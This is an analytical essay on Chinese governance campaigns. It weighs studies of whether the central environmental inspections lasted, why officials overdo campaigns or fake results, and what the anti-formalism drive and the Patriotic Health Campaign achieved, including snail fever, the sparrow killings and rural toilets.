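Pollution came back faster at state-owned plants that answered to the central government than at those that answered to a city or a lower level, even though the central government had ordered the inspections. This makes sense because city environment bureaus were left in charge afterwards, and they have little power over a company that outranks the city. Locally owned plants had more reason to worry about the bureaus, and Karplus and Wu suggest that some of them cut their output after the inspections. If so, part of the lasting improvement came from producing less electricity rather than producing it more cleanly.

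### Why other studies disagree

Wu and Hu (2019), in *Does the "Miracle Drug" of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?*, concluded that the benefits of inspection were only short-term. They used a regression discontinuity design to look for a sudden jump in air quality around the inspection date, after allowing for weather, season and holidays. The official air quality index, which combines six pollutants into one score, improved. But when they estimated the effect at intervals up to 60 days afterwards, the later estimates were no longer statistically significant.

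This is weaker evidence of a rebound than it sounds. The later estimates still pointed toward cleaner air, and the data covered only five months, so the study could easily have missed a modest lasting effect. Its method, which measures a jump around one date, is also badly suited to detecting slow changes. If cities started cleaning up when they heard a team was coming, the measured jump would understate the campaign's effect.

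Feng and colleagues ran a similar test on daily data from 285 cities between 2013 and April 2019. The index, which averaged 79.5, fell by about 2.7 points, and the result only just passed a lenient test of significance. They then followed each pollutant for a year after the teams left. Sulfur dioxide and PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometers across, including much ordinary dust) rose in the first month, but both were lower than expected in each of the next eleven. Fine particles fell in some months but not others, carbon monoxide hardly changed, and nitrogen dioxide and ozone were mostly higher.

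Feng and colleagues call this a "selective" reduction. People can see dust and smell sulfur dioxide, so they complain about them, and the inspection teams tracked what happened to complaints. Wu and Hu found that the inspections reduced particles and carbon monoxide but had no significant effect on sulfur dioxide. They offer a related explanation, that Beijing judged local governments on air quality mainly by particle levels. On either account, local officials worked hardest on the pollution that someone was likely to check.

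However, the lasting fall in PM10 is open to some doubt. The estimated reduction was nearly three times as large in the eighth month after the inspectors left as in the second. An inspection's effect might hold steady or fade, but it is hard to see why it would grow so much after more than half a year. A seasonal pattern or another policy seems a more likely cause. Any long follow-up is also difficult because no uninspected provinces were left for comparison by September 2017.

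The most favorable result is for water. Pan and Hong (2022), in *Benefits and costs of campaign-style environmental implementation*, used annual data from 500 cities for 2009–2018 and found that the inspections reduced water pollution by an average of 20.7%. They estimate the health benefits at $12.26 billion or more, with no additional economic cost. They attribute the improvement to fear among officials, punishment of companies and greater public involvement.

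Annual data cannot show whether pollution dropped sharply during the inspection and then partly recovered. But a reduction this large could not have come from the inspection month alone. Even if a city had completely stopped polluting its water for one month, its total for the year would have fallen by only about 8%. So either the improvement continued for much of the year or something else was reducing water pollution at the same time. Because the data end in 2018, they cannot show whether the gains lasted more than a year or two.

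These differences explain much of the disagreement. Karplus and Wu measured one gas close to the plants that emit it, where switching a scrubber on or off has a large effect. City-wide air also contains traffic fumes, construction dust and pollution blown in from elsewhere, which can hide the same change. Water pollution comes from different sources, and the firms responsible may have had different ways of reducing it. Comparisons of whole years also mostly capture whatever persisted, rather than the temporary response that dominates the weeks around a visit.

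Cities not yet inspected may also have reacted. Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Credible signaling to promote local compliance*, argue that each completed wave of inspections showed other local governments how serious Beijing was. They found that the inspections reduced pollution in the long run, partly because places awaiting inspection started to comply. The response depended on how close those places were to where the signal came from, both geographically and in the hierarchy. If they are right, comparisons with cities not yet inspected understate the total effect, because those cities were getting cleaner too.

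For coal plants, I expect the truth is close to Karplus and Wu's estimate that most of the gain fades but some remains.

### Reversible and lasting responses

Whether an improvement lasts depends largely on how the polluter achieved it. Switching on a scrubber, cutting output for a month or closing an illegal coal mine is easy to reverse, but replacing equipment or moving a factory is hard to reverse. In a summary of their early results, Karplus and Wu (2019) suggest that firms choose between temporary and lasting changes partly by how long they expect the pressure to last and how often they expect it to return.

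Suppose a coal plant's scrubber costs 1 million yuan a month to run, and the fine for leaving it off is 5 million. In an ordinary month, inspectors have a 5% chance of catching the plant, so the expected fine is 0.25 million yuan and the manager leaves the scrubber off. During a crackdown, the chance rises to 80% and the expected fine to 4 million, so the manager turns it on. When the crackdown ends, the manager turns it off again.

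The owner could instead spend 20 million yuan on a retrofit that cuts the scrubber's running cost to 0.2 million a month. This is less than the expected fine even in an ordinary month, so the owner would run the scrubber all year.

| Invented example, million yuan per month | Ordinary month | Crackdown month |
|---|---|---|
| Expected fine with the scrubber off | 0.25 | 4 |
| Cost of running the old scrubber | 1 | 1 |
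| Cheapest option without the retrofit | 0.25 (off) | 1 (on) |
| Running cost with the retrofit | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Saving from the retrofit | 0.05 | 0.8 |

If the owner expects a single crackdown month, the retrofit saves 0.8 million yuan in that month and 0.05 million in every month after it, so it takes 32 years to pay for itself. If crackdowns fill three months of every year, the retrofit saves 2.85 million yuan a year and pays for itself in about seven years. A crackdown can therefore lead to a lasting change, rather than a temporary response, if the owner expects enough crackdowns to follow.

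The real inspections have been much less frequent than that. With one crackdown month every three years, which is closer to the actual schedule, the payback time in this example is more than 23 years. When the first round began, plant managers also did not know there would be a second, so it was reasonable for them to treat the visit as a one-off. According to the 2020 draft by Karplus and Wu, the central government announced only in December 2017, after the first round was over, that it would repeat the inspections.

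Steady enforcement would work better in the example. If inspectors had a 15% chance each month of catching the plant, with no crackdowns, the retrofit would pay for itself in about three years. This would also take less inspecting, since three crackdown months a year raise the average monthly chance to almost 24%. Much of the crackdown's effort is wasted on this plant, because a 20% chance is already enough to make running the old scrubber worthwhile. But everyday inspection is the city environment bureau's job, and Beijing sent teams because the bureau was reluctant to do it.

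Some real companies did respond in ways that are hard to undo. Shen and colleagues describe Laoganma, a maker of popular chili sauce and a major taxpayer in the city of Guiyang. Residents had complained for years about greasy fumes from its plants. To attract the company, the local government had taken over responsibility for its pollution control and signed a contract that limited the environment bureau's power to enforce the rules.

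When the inspectors reached the province in April 2017, they received 19 complaints about Laoganma in three days. They called the company in four times that year, and the city and provincial governments put pressure on it too. Laoganma eventually solved the problem by adopting new technology and moving a factory. It is unlikely to move the factory back just because the inspectors have left. However, Laoganma is famous and attracted an unusual amount of attention, and few of the 29,000 punished firms can have had the same treatment.

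Ding, Gao and colleagues, in *Governmental inspection and local legislation on environmental protection*, found that inspections also increased both the number and the quality of local environmental laws. A law will usually outlast the campaign that led to it, but local officials may not enforce it, just as they were not enforcing China's existing emission standards.

### When inspections become regular

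The second round of inspections ran from 2019 to 2022, and a third began in late 2023. Shen, Wang and Zhang call this a regularized campaign, one that the government repeats in waves. In a note announcing their latest paper, Shen (2025) says it combines features of standing institutions and one-off campaigns. It is supposed to keep some of its effect between waves because officials and firms know that another is coming.

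To test this, Shen and colleagues obtained confidential government data on firms in six heavily polluting industries, with 16,870 yearly records for 2014–2018. Automatic monitors in the firms' smokestacks showed how often each firm exceeded the limits for particles, sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. The researchers asked whether firms that mattered more to the local economy broke the rules more often, because a city that depends on one steelworks for much of its output has good reason to go easy on it.

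In 2014–2016, firms with a larger share of their city's industrial output committed more violations. The estimated slope fell from 0.066 in those years to 0.002 in 2017–2018, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The relationship weakened gradually after the inspections began and was no longer significant by 2018. Before the inspections, it came mostly from cities whose party secretary had been in office for two years or less. Shen and colleagues think this is because local leaders enforce important policies more vigorously as they get closer to being considered for promotion.

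The published version, *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance* (Shen, Wang and Zhang 2025), adds that the more influential firms had also faced fewer penalties before the inspections, despite committing more violations. These gaps narrowed significantly too, which is good evidence that powerful firms lost some of their protection.

The study is much weaker evidence that pollution stayed down. It measures the difference between more and less important firms, which can shrink while total pollution stays the same or rises. For example, all the firms in a city could go back to breaking the rules equally often. So these results don't contradict Karplus and Wu's finding that sulfur dioxide around coal plants largely rebounded.

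The study also has no uninspected comparison group, so any other change in 2017 or 2018 that made large firms behave better could explain the result. Shen and colleagues considered a difference-in-differences design but rejected it, partly because the teams inspected whole provinces at a time and the study needed to compare firms within the same province. They did rule out some alternatives. For example, continued pressure from residents is an unlikely explanation because public complaints rose only during the month of an inspection and then quickly dwindled.

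Timing is a more serious problem for the claim about regularization. The government announced in December 2017 that the inspections would return, but the data end in 2018, before the second round, so they cover only one year in which firms knew the campaign would be repeated. The effect in that year could also be left over from the first round, since officials had just seen thousands of their colleagues punished. A better test would follow the same firms through the second and third rounds to see whether violations rise again between rounds.

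The smokestack data are also open to doubt, because firms have an obvious motive to tamper with the monitors. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared such data with satellite measurements after a stricter standard took effect in 2014. The monitors showed sulfur dioxide falling by 13.9%, but the declines in the satellite data averaged only about half those the plants reported. Shen and colleagues used an official version of the data with some errors corrected, and cited a study that found no significant manipulation. They also discarded the highest 1% of readings as probable malfunctions, which may have removed some real violations.

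Mengying Wu, the co-author of the coal-plant research, found signs that repetition can weaken a campaign. Wu's 2023 MIT thesis, *Local official and polluter accountability in China's environmental inspections*, also examined the "lookback" round that the government ran about two years after the first. Scrutiny from above had less effect the second time, as plants learned how seriously to take it. A manager who polluted after the first visit and wasn't punished has less to fear from the next one. But Beijing's direct attention to the plants that outranked their cities may have made the effect last longer.

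This suggests that repetition only helps if the inspectors have real power over the firms they visit. Dong, Ran and colleagues, in *Recentralization and the long-lasting effect of campaign-style enforcement*, reached a similar conclusion about a different tool, the environmental "administrative talks" held between 2014 and 2016. They found that the effects could outlast the short term when the central government, which already had formal authority over the issue, took back actual authority too.

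The third round has moved in this direction. *New round of central environmental inspections under upgraded rules* (2025), which summarizes a report by the Chinese magazine Caixin, describes regulations of May 2025 that gave the inspections a higher legal status and formalized their procedures. That month, eight teams went to five provincial-level regions and three large state-owned power companies (Huaneng, Datang and State Power Investment Corporation). Inspecting these companies directly makes sense if centrally owned plants return to polluting fastest. The inspection office also warned local governments against sudden blanket shutdowns, which clean the air only for the length of a visit.

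Lasting improvements were still behind schedule in some places. *Inspectors rip cities over air pollution management* (Hou and Yuan, 2025) reports that in June 2025 inspectors criticized three cities in Inner Mongolia and Shandong for letting in heavily polluting industries without limits on capacity, and for failing to make sure that companies finished their ultra-low-emission upgrades on time. Inspectors had first visited both regions by 2017, so the prospect of their return had not been enough to get the upgrades done on time.

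## Why do officials overdo campaigns or fake the results?

Chinese officials often go further in a campaign than their leaders asked, which is why inspectors warned local governments in 2025 against blanket shutdowns. Officials also often report results they haven't achieved. Both behaviors protect an official whose career depends on satisfying the level above.

### How pressure grows on the way down

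A county leader who closes too few polluting workshops may lose a promotion for being lax. Closing too many hurts the owners and workers, but they have no say in the promotion. If the leader doesn't know how many closures will satisfy the city, it is safer to close a few extra.

Targets grow for a similar reason. Suppose Beijing tells the provinces to cut coal use by 10%. A province expects some of its cities to fall short, so it asks all of them for 12%. If the levels below also raise the target by a fifth, the cities ask their counties for 14.4% and the counties ask their townships for about 17%. Each level only allowed for some failures below it, and nobody wanted a cut of 17%. Officials call the practice *cengceng jiama*, or adding weight at every level.

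Inspections can multiply in the same way. In December 2023 the party's discipline body, the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, described a drive to tidy up villages in Xi county, Henan. The city that oversees the county made secret visits every month and graded results every quarter. The county issued a bulletin every day, ranked its townships every week, compared them every two weeks and handed out rewards and punishments every month. One township posted photographs of the village party secretaries at the top and bottom of its rankings.

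The county had ordered that weeds along main roads be cut regularly to about 10 centimeters. Workers cut the same verges again and again, especially on routes that visiting leaders often took, while the back streets of the villages stayed filthy. In one roadside village, officials had 12 houses painted white and given new tiles, and did nothing to the rest. The county both overdid the campaign and faked its results by putting far too much work into the places its superiors would see and very little into the others.

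All this checking takes time from other duties. Chen Meiling (2025), in *Formalism eased for grassroots authorities*, describes a neighborhood office in Hubei that once had 44 plaques on its walls, each representing a task with its own records, documents and assessments. An office this busy will probably favor whatever its superiors are checking that month, as cities did with air pollution.

Officials are tempted to fake results when they can't meet a target. Zhang Nandiyang, a professor of public administration at Renmin University, writes in China Youth Daily (2025) that higher offices often pass their own work down without checking whether local officials can do it. Local officials with too little money or guidance then do the work only for show, and some invent the work or the data. Zhang adds that they are often unable, unwilling or afraid to tell their superiors about the problem.

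Asking the public doesn't necessarily help. Another article in China Youth Daily collects reports of rigged satisfaction surveys. One government website would not let users submit ratings below three stars. Some offices handed out sheets with model answers, and some questionnaires offered only "very satisfied", "satisfied" and "basically satisfied" as answers. Staff whose pay depended on the scores also begged people for good ones.

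Officials do not always respond like this, however. Chen (2021), in *Campaigns, Bureaucratic Cooperation, and State Performance in China*, distinguishes four responses, which depend on how much incentive and pressure a campaign creates:

- **Substantive cooperation**, in which officials really work toward the goal.
- **Performative cooperation**, in which they put on a show of doing so.
- **Overzealous implementation**, in which they go too far.
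- **Bureaucratic inertia**, in which they do little.

Chen illustrates these with campaigns for land expropriation, poverty alleviation, village mergers and moral education, and argues that the kind of cooperation determines how effectively the state can use its bureaucracy. More pressure doesn't always get more done. It may move an idle office to act, but it mainly gives an office that can't meet the goal a reason to pretend it has. The categories can also overlap, as Xi county's roadsides show.

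### The Great Leap Forward

False reports are most dangerous when the state acts on them. In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, which merged farms into huge communes and was supposed to raise farm and industrial output quickly. Officials who doubted it had good reason to keep quiet. In the Anti-Rightist Campaign the year before, the party had punished more than half a million people, many for criticism it had invited. In Henan, the party replaced a cautious provincial leader, Pan Fusheng, with an enthusiast, Wu Zhipu.

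Localities then competed to report record harvests, a practice called "launching satellites" after the Soviet Sputnik. In September 1958 Huanjiang county, in Guangxi, claimed to have harvested 65 tonnes of rice from one *mu* (a fifteenth of a hectare), more than a hundred times the average yield in China today. Officials had dug up nearly ripe plants from other fields and packed them into one.

Next to claims like these, a county that reported honestly looked like a failure or an opponent of the campaign. The government announced a national grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, when the true figure was about 200 million.

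The state also used reported harvests to decide how much grain to take. Suppose a village grows 100 tonnes and the state takes 30%, which leaves the village 70. If its leaders report 200 tonnes, the state takes 60 and leaves 40. The leaders can't ask for the difference back without admitting that they lied. In 1957 the state procured about a quarter of the national harvest. In 1959 it procured nearly 40% of a much smaller one, although it later sold some of this grain back to the countryside.

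Mao knew by the spring of 1959 that officials were exaggerating, and told rural cadres to be more realistic. That summer, at a meeting of party leaders at Lushan, the defense minister Peng Dehuai criticized the Great Leap Forward in a private letter to Mao. Mao circulated the letter, dismissed Peng and began a campaign against "right opportunists". Admitting a shortage became dangerous again, and in many places cadres searched villages for grain that they accused peasants of hiding. Most estimates of deaths in the famine range from about 15 million to 45 million.

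False reporting was one of several causes of the disaster. Bad weather, the transfer of farm workers to steelmaking and the killing of sparrows, which eat insects, reduced the harvest. False reports led the state to take grain that villages needed, and the purge after Lushan delayed the correction. The leadership could have learned the truth in 1959 if it had wanted to, so better statistics alone would not have prevented the disaster.

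### Why Taiwan's rural campaign went better

Taiwan and South Korea also used campaigns to modernize their villages, without such a catastrophe. In *Mobilizing for Development* (2020), the political scientist Kristen Looney compares Taiwan and South Korea from the 1950s to the 1970s with China from the 1980s to the 2000s. Looney judges Taiwan's rural development the most successful and China's the least. Teets, Gold and colleagues (2021) debate the book with Looney in *Kristen E. Looney's Mobilizing for Development*.

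Looney considers campaigns a high-risk, high-reward strategy. They can change more places faster than ordinary institutions can, partly because they bypass people who benefit from the existing arrangements. But the pressure for dramatic results also leads officials to fake compliance or go too far. Looney thinks campaigns work only under narrow conditions: the goal is development rather than taking resources from the countryside, the central government controls local officials, and villagers have a real role.

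Taiwan came closest to meeting these conditions, largely because of its farmers' associations. They had links to the government, so they could influence policy, and enough independence to speak for farmers. They lobbied for a change in rural policy and helped bring about the Community Development Campaign of the 1970s. South Korea's agricultural cooperatives had links to the state but little independence from it, and China's farmers' organizations had neither. In principle, an organization like Taiwan's can tell the government that a local official is neglecting the work or pushing it too far, and the official can't easily silence it.

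Looney's main Chinese case is Ganzhou, the city in Jiangxi whose village improvements turned into a demolition drive after it became a national model. Participation in Ganzhou looked extensive. More than 24,000 villages set up peasant councils of five to fifteen members, and villagers contributed cash and labor. But the city also sent 39,000 officials to the villages in work teams, which remade many people's homes and communities without asking them.

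The goal had also become unclear. Many people thought the program was meant to speed up urbanization and raise consumer spending as well as improve villages. In the roundtable, Looney argues that these mixed signals from Beijing gave local officials more discretion, which they used to demolish and rebuild entire villages and to take land. A clear goal would have made this harder to justify, though officials in Xi county overdid even a task as simple as cutting weeds.

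The political scientist Lynette Ong objects to Looney's choice of periods. The study's coverage of China starts in the 1980s, which leaves out Mao's rural campaigns, including the Great Leap, and Ong asks whether this predisposed Looney to certain findings. Looney replies that China in the 1980s was about as developed as Taiwan and South Korea were in the 1950s, while Mao's communes made the earlier period too different to compare. This is a reasonable defense of the ranking, since China already comes last and including the Leap would only have reinforced that. It is a weaker defense of the claim that campaigns can bring high rewards, because leaving out the worst campaign makes campaigns in general look safer than they are.

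The evidence that farmers' associations prevented excesses is also thin. Jessica Teets wanted to see a case of farmers correcting a campaign that was going wrong, and Looney concedes that the sources, mostly aggregated, did not provide one. Julia Strauss suggests another explanation, that Taiwan's officials divided the work into concrete jobs that were easy to measure, such as building roads and bringing electricity and clean water to remote villages. South Korea's campaign fits this idea, since it did better at replacing thatched roofs with tiles than at getting farmers to plant an unpopular high-yield rice.

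Both explanations may be right. An official can fake a clean village for an afternoon more easily than a working water supply, and residents are more likely to expose the fake if they have an organization that the official doesn't control.

### Gas boilers and shop signs

In 2017 the Chinese government wanted at least three million households in and around 28 northern cities to stop heating with coal before the winter. Local governments exceeded the target. Some banned coal or removed stoves before the gas supply was ready, and there was not enough gas for everyone they had connected, so some homes and schools went without heat. In early December the environment ministry told the cities to let people burn coal wherever the new heating was not yet working.

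The officials responsible had done roughly what the campaign rewarded. An introduction to Feng's article on environmental campaigns notes that local governments often take the blame even when they have done as they were told. When they close polluting sites and people get angry, critics blame the local officials for acting indiscriminately (*yidaoqie*, literally "one cut of the knife") instead of blaming the central campaign.

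The campaign in Sanhe, a city in Hebei near Beijing, began locally. According to a notice from the party's anti-formalism office and the General Office of the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, city leaders introduced planning guidelines from July 2024 that banned red and blue from shop signs, except those of chain brands. To get quick results, the city ran two "hundred-day" drives, with frequent inspections and published rankings. Enforcement officers changed the colors of more than 1,800 signs, including some belonging to the exempt chains. The party leadership removed the city's party chief.

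A dismissal like this should make other officials more careful about going too far, but most who overdo a campaign can still expect to get away with it. Superiors may check for slow progress every week, while punishment for excess usually comes late and only if someone outside the local hierarchy notices.

### Can a campaign cure the faults of campaigns?

The party calls much of this behavior "formalism" (*xingshi zhuyi*), which means attending to appearances and procedure at the expense of results. It includes showpiece projects, needless meetings and excessive paperwork. In August 2024 the party and the State Council issued rules on reducing these burdens, the first with the standing of a party regulation. Leaders have since pursued the effort with many of the tools of a campaign, such as special actions, inspections and publicly naming offenders.

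The official results for 2025 are impressive. Xiong, Liu and Wang (2026), reporters for the state news agency Xinhua, write that the number of new government apps fell by 93.3% and that officials closed or merged more than 3,700 existing ones. Central authorities publicized 11 cases of misconduct, and provinces and cities publicized more than 1,500. The reporters also write that central departments cut the forms they send to townships and villages by 57.2%. In a survey by the National Bureau of Statistics, 91.7% of staff in party and government offices, public institutions and companies said they were satisfied with efforts against formalism where they worked.

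The survey is the weakest of this evidence, since it asked many people to rate their own employers in a system where low scores can cause trouble. The cut in forms matters more, but it covers only those from central departments, and provinces, cities and counties send forms too. There is some encouraging evidence from Hainan, where Xinhua (August 2026) reports that the average township filled in 26 forms a month, down from 96, after the province introduced a shared system that reuses data officials have already entered.

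Other reductions are easier to fake. Chen Muyuan, a young official who has worked in village and township government and in a local anti-formalism office, describes in China Youth Daily how some places met their quotas for cutting documents and meetings. They issued fewer documents with official serial numbers but more without them, and held fewer scheduled meetings but more impromptu and online ones. Some offices got around limits on inspections by calling their visits "research". Chen Muyuan says that colleagues mostly praise the drive, but that formalism rebounds as soon as the pressure eases.

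Campaigns against pollution have the same problem. The number of documents is a target, and officials can meet it most easily by changing what counts as a document. Even the party's 2025 study campaign on official conduct produced paperwork. Xiong and colleagues report that Xi Jinping complained that officials should not treat the word count of their study notes as an achievement.

The campaign continued in 2026. Xinhua's *Senior CPC official calls for deepened efforts to curb pointless formalities* (2026) reports that at a July 10 meeting, Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, linked the campaign to another party-wide one, on the "correct view of performance". According to a fuller account in the Beijing News, the meeting also called for a serious effort against statistical fraud and for more truthful assessment results. Five days later, Xinhua published a notice that criticized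 the cities of Zhangzhou and Nanping, in Fujian, for doing too little about such fraud. The People's Daily (August 2026) summarized the problem as assessing results without verifying them, and rewarding false figures instead of punishing them. By then, the central authorities had publicized 27 cases of formalism in about two years, a small number for a country with more than 2,800 county-level governments. In November, Henan's provincial leaders met to discuss further cases and plan the next steps.

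Lectures on the correct view of performance are unlikely to change much, because most of these officials already understand their incentives. Ran Aobo, a Tsinghua University researcher cited in China Daily (2025), puts much of the blame on superiors who set unrealistic goals without understanding local conditions, and on local officials who then try to please them. Punishing only the local officials does not address the unrealistic goals.

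Some of the other measures have a better chance of lasting. Every township now has a published list of its duties, and higher departments may not assign it tasks that are not on the list. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that some places still assign such tasks, but a township can at least point to the list. Zhejiang has started to collect some economic statistics directly from companies' accounting systems. At one large firm, more than ten people used to go through over 2,000 invoices by hand each month for a single report on output. According to the People's Daily, the direct link also gives officials fewer chances to alter the figures.

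These are changes to routine administration, and they can keep working after leaders turn to something else. The drive against formalism probably helped to get them adopted, so a campaign can reduce some of the problems that campaigns cause. The drive has done much less to make it safe for officials to report bad news honestly. Zhang Nandiyang proposes a channel through which grassroots officials could complain directly to the central government about excessive demands. This would bypass the superiors who made the demands, but those superiors would still decide the officials' promotions.

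## What did the sanitation and epidemic campaigns leave behind?

The Patriotic Health Campaign has lasted more than seventy years, unusually long for a party campaign. It began in 1952, during the Korean War, when the Chinese government accused the United States of waging germ warfare. Officials told citizens to kill flies and rats, clean their streets and protect their wells. The party has launched new waves ever since, and a network of committees has kept the campaign going between them.

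The goals of the Patriotic Health Movement have changed greatly. According to *Governance function analysis of the Patriotic Health Movement in China*, officials first concentrated on compulsory immunization, clean water, and controlling the pests that spread infectious diseases such as plague. From 1955 they paid more attention to unhealthy habits and customs. The campaign stopped during the Cultural Revolution, the upheaval of Mao's last decade, and restarted in 1979 with a program that covered almost all of public health, from drinking water to health education.

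The national committee in charge of the campaign dates from the 1950s. It has managed China's healthy-city program since 1989, and every April it sponsors a month of cleaning and health education. *Gaps and Directions in Addressing Non-Communicable and Chronic Diseases in China* counts the campaign among the country's three important health-promotion projects, so officials now also use the campaign, which began as a drive against germs and insects, to prevent illnesses like heart disease.

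The survival of these committees is only weak evidence that the campaign's effects have lasted. They mostly coordinate other departments, which takes few resources, and their staff could take on new work whenever the old work ran out. The offices that vaccinated and treated people mattered more. In 1949 China had 11 specialized centers for disease prevention and treatment, according to *The development and reform of public health in China*. By 1957 more than two-thirds of its roughly 2,050 counties had either a center for a particular disease or an epidemic prevention station modeled on Soviet ones.

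*Communicable disease control in China*, which gives that figure, also describes the most durable success of the period. Between 1950 and 1952 health workers vaccinated more than 512 million of China's roughly 600 million people against smallpox, and the last outbreak came in 1960. Smallpox lives only in humans, so vaccination could stop once the disease had disappeared worldwide, whereas most of the campaign's other targets needed continued work.

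### Snail fever

Schistosomiasis, or snail fever, is caused by parasitic worms that spend part of their lives in freshwater snails and part in people. Its effects include fatigue, anemia and stunted growth (Pinna Pintor 2017, *Book Review*), and heavy infections can kill. In 1949 about 11.6 million people in China had it, nearly all of them along the Yangtze River or farther south.

Mao ordered the elimination of schistosomiasis in 1955, and a national plan the next year allowed seven years to achieve it. Villagers dug up or buried the snails that carry the parasite, often while working on irrigation. According to Guo and Chen (2026), in *Lessons from history*, provinces and counties set up specialized stations in 1957 and promoted a three-day treatment with an antimony compound. In 1958 Yujiang county, in Jiangxi, became the first to declare the disease eliminated, and Mao wrote a poem,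 "Farewell to the God of Plague", to celebrate.

Other places then exaggerated their own success. When the central government reviewed the work in 1963, it found that the disease had returned in some areas that had declared it gone. It told officials to consolidate their gains instead of declaring more areas free of the disease. By about 1982 or 1983, the number of infected people had fallen below one million, and the area where the snails lived had shrunk by more than 75%. These figures are approximate, but a fall of more than 90% in infections is too large to attribute to poor record-keeping.

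It is less clear that clearing snails was the main reason. In *Farewell to the God of Plague*, the historian Miriam Gross describes villagers picking up snails with chopsticks. The work was tedious and took time away from farming, and many villagers and local leaders resisted it. Gross concludes that the success came from treating patients, which got much less publicity, rather than from the celebrated prevention campaign. Doctors the party had sent from the cities did much of this treatment, together with educated young people in the villages.

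Gross's explanation fits the incentives well. A sick farmer has a personal reason to take medicine, but clearing a ditch mostly helps other people, and a few surviving snails can repopulate it. But treatment alone leaves people open to reinfection the next time they wade into the water. Internationally, programs with widespread snail control have reduced the disease far more than those with little, although richer countries were also more likely to control snails.

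Both accounts could be true of different places. Guo and Chen report good results in the hills and along canals, where snails live in narrow strips that people can clear, but poor results around the big lakes, where vast marshes flood. Treatment would have been even more important in the lake regions. The modern drug praziquantel arrived too late to explain most of the national decline.

Treatment and snail control had to continue for decades after the poem. The specialized stations made this possible, although the Cultural Revolution badly disrupted them. The disease has still not quite disappeared. *Last mile surveillance can end neglected diseases* reports on researchers who tracked it from 2013 to 2026 in parts of rural southwest China where it had persisted despite control efforts.

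### Sparrows and the famine

The Four Pests drive of 1958, the best-known wave of the Patriotic Health Campaign, did lasting damage. It targeted rats, flies and mosquitoes, which spread disease, and sparrows, which Mao added because farmers had complained that the birds ate grain.

Biologists objected to killing the sparrows. Zhu Xi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, pointed out that sparrows also eat insects and that Frederick the Great of Prussia had regretted trying to get rid of them in 1744. Insects can make up 70–80% of a young sparrow's diet. Mao went ahead, and millions of people destroyed nests, smashed eggs and banged pots to keep the birds in the air until they dropped from exhaustion. They killed an estimated two billion sparrows in two years.

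Historians have long suspected that killing sparrows contributed to the famine of the Great Leap Forward by letting crop pests multiply. Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Campaigning for Extinction*. Because nobody counted sparrows in the 1950s, they used an ecological model to estimate how well each county's climate and terrain suited the birds. Counties with good sparrow habitat presumably had more sparrows to lose. If killing sparrows damaged harvests, these counties should have done worse than others after 1958, but not before.

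The researchers took harvest figures for 610 rural counties from county histories. Local committees had compiled most of these histories in the 1990s, when officials no longer had a reason to inflate the figures. Harvests in counties with good and poor sparrow habitat had followed broadly similar paths before the drive, but diverged afterwards. An increase of one standard deviation in habitat quality, a typical difference between counties, was associated with a fall of 5.3% in rice output and 8.7% in wheat output between 1958 and 1961.

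Sweet potatoes, which grow underground out of reach of locusts, did not suffer in the same way. Their output rose more in counties with good sparrow habitat, especially from 1960, when the government let farmers grow them on private plots. This helps rule out drought or a general collapse of farm work as the explanation, since either would probably have hurt sweet potatoes too.

State grain procurement made the crop losses deadlier. Officials expected bigger harvests where there were fewer sparrows, so they took more grain from the counties where output had fallen most. In 1960, Vice Premier Tan Zhenlin was still praising the campaign's results. That year, a county one standard deviation more suitable for sparrows had 3.3 more deaths per 1,000 people (9.6% of the average death rate). Frank and colleagues think killing sparrows would probably not have caused all these deaths without the grain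 procurement.

They attribute nearly two million deaths and almost a fifth of the grain lost during the famine to the drive. I trust the direction of these results more than the totals. With a continuous habitat score, the effect on deaths is clear in 1960, but the average over 1958–61 is too imprecise to rule out zero. A simpler comparison of counties above and below the median for habitat gives a clearer result of about five extra deaths per 1,000 people a year. The study also has no direct records of insect outbreaks, because the counties did not keep them systematically.

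By late 1959 the insects were hard to ignore, and the party secretary of the Academy of Sciences sent Mao a report on the costs and benefits of sparrows. Mao called off the killing in March 1960 and replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list of pests. By then sparrows had nearly vanished from China, and the government reportedly imported 250,000 from the Soviet Union. Rice and wheat harvests in the worst-affected counties did not recover until about 1964 or 1965, some four or five years after the killing ended.

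### Toilets without sewers

For decades the Patriotic Health committees also led the effort to improve rural toilets. The national health commission told a Shanghai newspaper in 2017 that the central government had spent 8.38 billion yuan since 2004 to build or improve about 21 million of them. It admitted that some areas maintained the toilets badly and were slow to remove the waste.

Xi Jinping had already turned this program into a campaign in 2015, when he called for a "toilet revolution" that began at tourist sites and soon spread to villages. DW's *China targets 'toilet revolution'* (2017) reported that China would finish 71,000 toilets by the end of that year, well above its original target. According to KACU (2018), an American public radio station, the first 68,000 cost 21 billion yuan, or about 309,000 yuan each. The coal-mining city of Linfen had 40 "five-star" public toilets,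 and some of the city's toilets looked like castles and human faces. China Daily's *Year-ender* (2021) reported another 64,000 toilets built or renovated at tourist attractions from 2018 to 2020.

Village households each got much less money. The government wanted 85% of rural households to have sanitary toilets by 2020 and all of them by 2030. In 2019, the central government pledged an additional 7 billion yuan and aimed to renovate more than 12 million household toilets that year, according to Caixin's *‘Toilet Revolution’ Gets $1 Billion Funding Boost* (2019). A former official in one Hunan county told the magazine that households there could claim back 1,000 yuan for a job that typically cost about 2,000. Some other places had demolished old toilets without the money to replace them.

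Officials reported refitting 40 million household toilets by the end of 2020, bringing coverage to 68%. But coverage was already 78.5% in 2015, according to an official yearbook. Lan, Ku and Zhan (2024), in *Aesthetic Governance and China’s Rural Toilet Revolution*, suspect that the government changed its measure after 2018. The published percentages are therefore of little use for judging how much the campaign increased coverage.

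People who got new toilets mostly liked them. *Leveraging a sanitation value chain framework could address implementation challenges* (2024) describes a 2019 survey of 656 rural households in ten provinces. Of the 251 that had renovated their toilets in the previous five years, 78% said the result met their expectations, and more than 90% said it had improved their living conditions. Local authorities supplied the list of people to interview, so the true figures may be lower, but many families probably did benefit.

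More worryingly, about 88% of all the households in the survey had no formal arrangement for running their toilets after construction, such as having someone empty the tanks and take the waste for treatment. A new tank takes time to fill, so a survey soon after installation could find many owners satisfied with toilets that would later become a nuisance.

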